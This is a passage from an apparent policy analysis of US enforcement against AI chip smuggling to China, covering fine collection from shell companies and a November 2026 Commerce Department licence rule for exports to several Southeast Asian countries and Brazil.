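CNAS argues that extra funding would probably pay for itself because several of the schemes reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. That assumes the government can collect the money. The US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, and many of the buyers are in China. Large fines are easier to collect from an established manufacturer, but prosecutors would first have to show that the manufacturer was responsible, not just a customer or employee.

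### The November 2026 licence rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule that changes which shipments are unlawful by requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick had determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain licences. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which let the agency skip the usual public comment period.

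Companies with headquarters in the United States qualify for the exception only if they meet reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The rule also restricts supplies to overseas data centres that companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes use to train advanced AI models. This restriction covers remote access, which the smuggling estimates exclude because the chips never enter China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

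The main benefit for investigators is that BIS will see many of these sales before they happen. An applicant has to name the buyer and the use, and BIS can refuse a company that has no data centre. Licence records would also show how many chips each buyer was supposed to have, which would make later checks more useful. Prosecutors may also find their cases easier, because they no longer have to prove that controlled servers sent to Malaysia without a licence or an exception were going on to China.

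The rule also creates a lot of work for an already understaffed agency, and it covers only some of the known routes. The shipments that C4ADS identified went through Vietnam and India as well as Malaysia, and in the Taiwanese case eight servers allegedly went through Japan. But companies seem to have reacted faster to the rule than to the prosecutions. Nanos and colleagues cite a South Korean report that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They also report that banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

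The rule will also make future case numbers harder to compare with those from 2025 and 2026. Some sales that were lawful in October 2026 are now offences if made without a licence, so prosecutors could bring more cases in 2027 even if fewer chips reach China.
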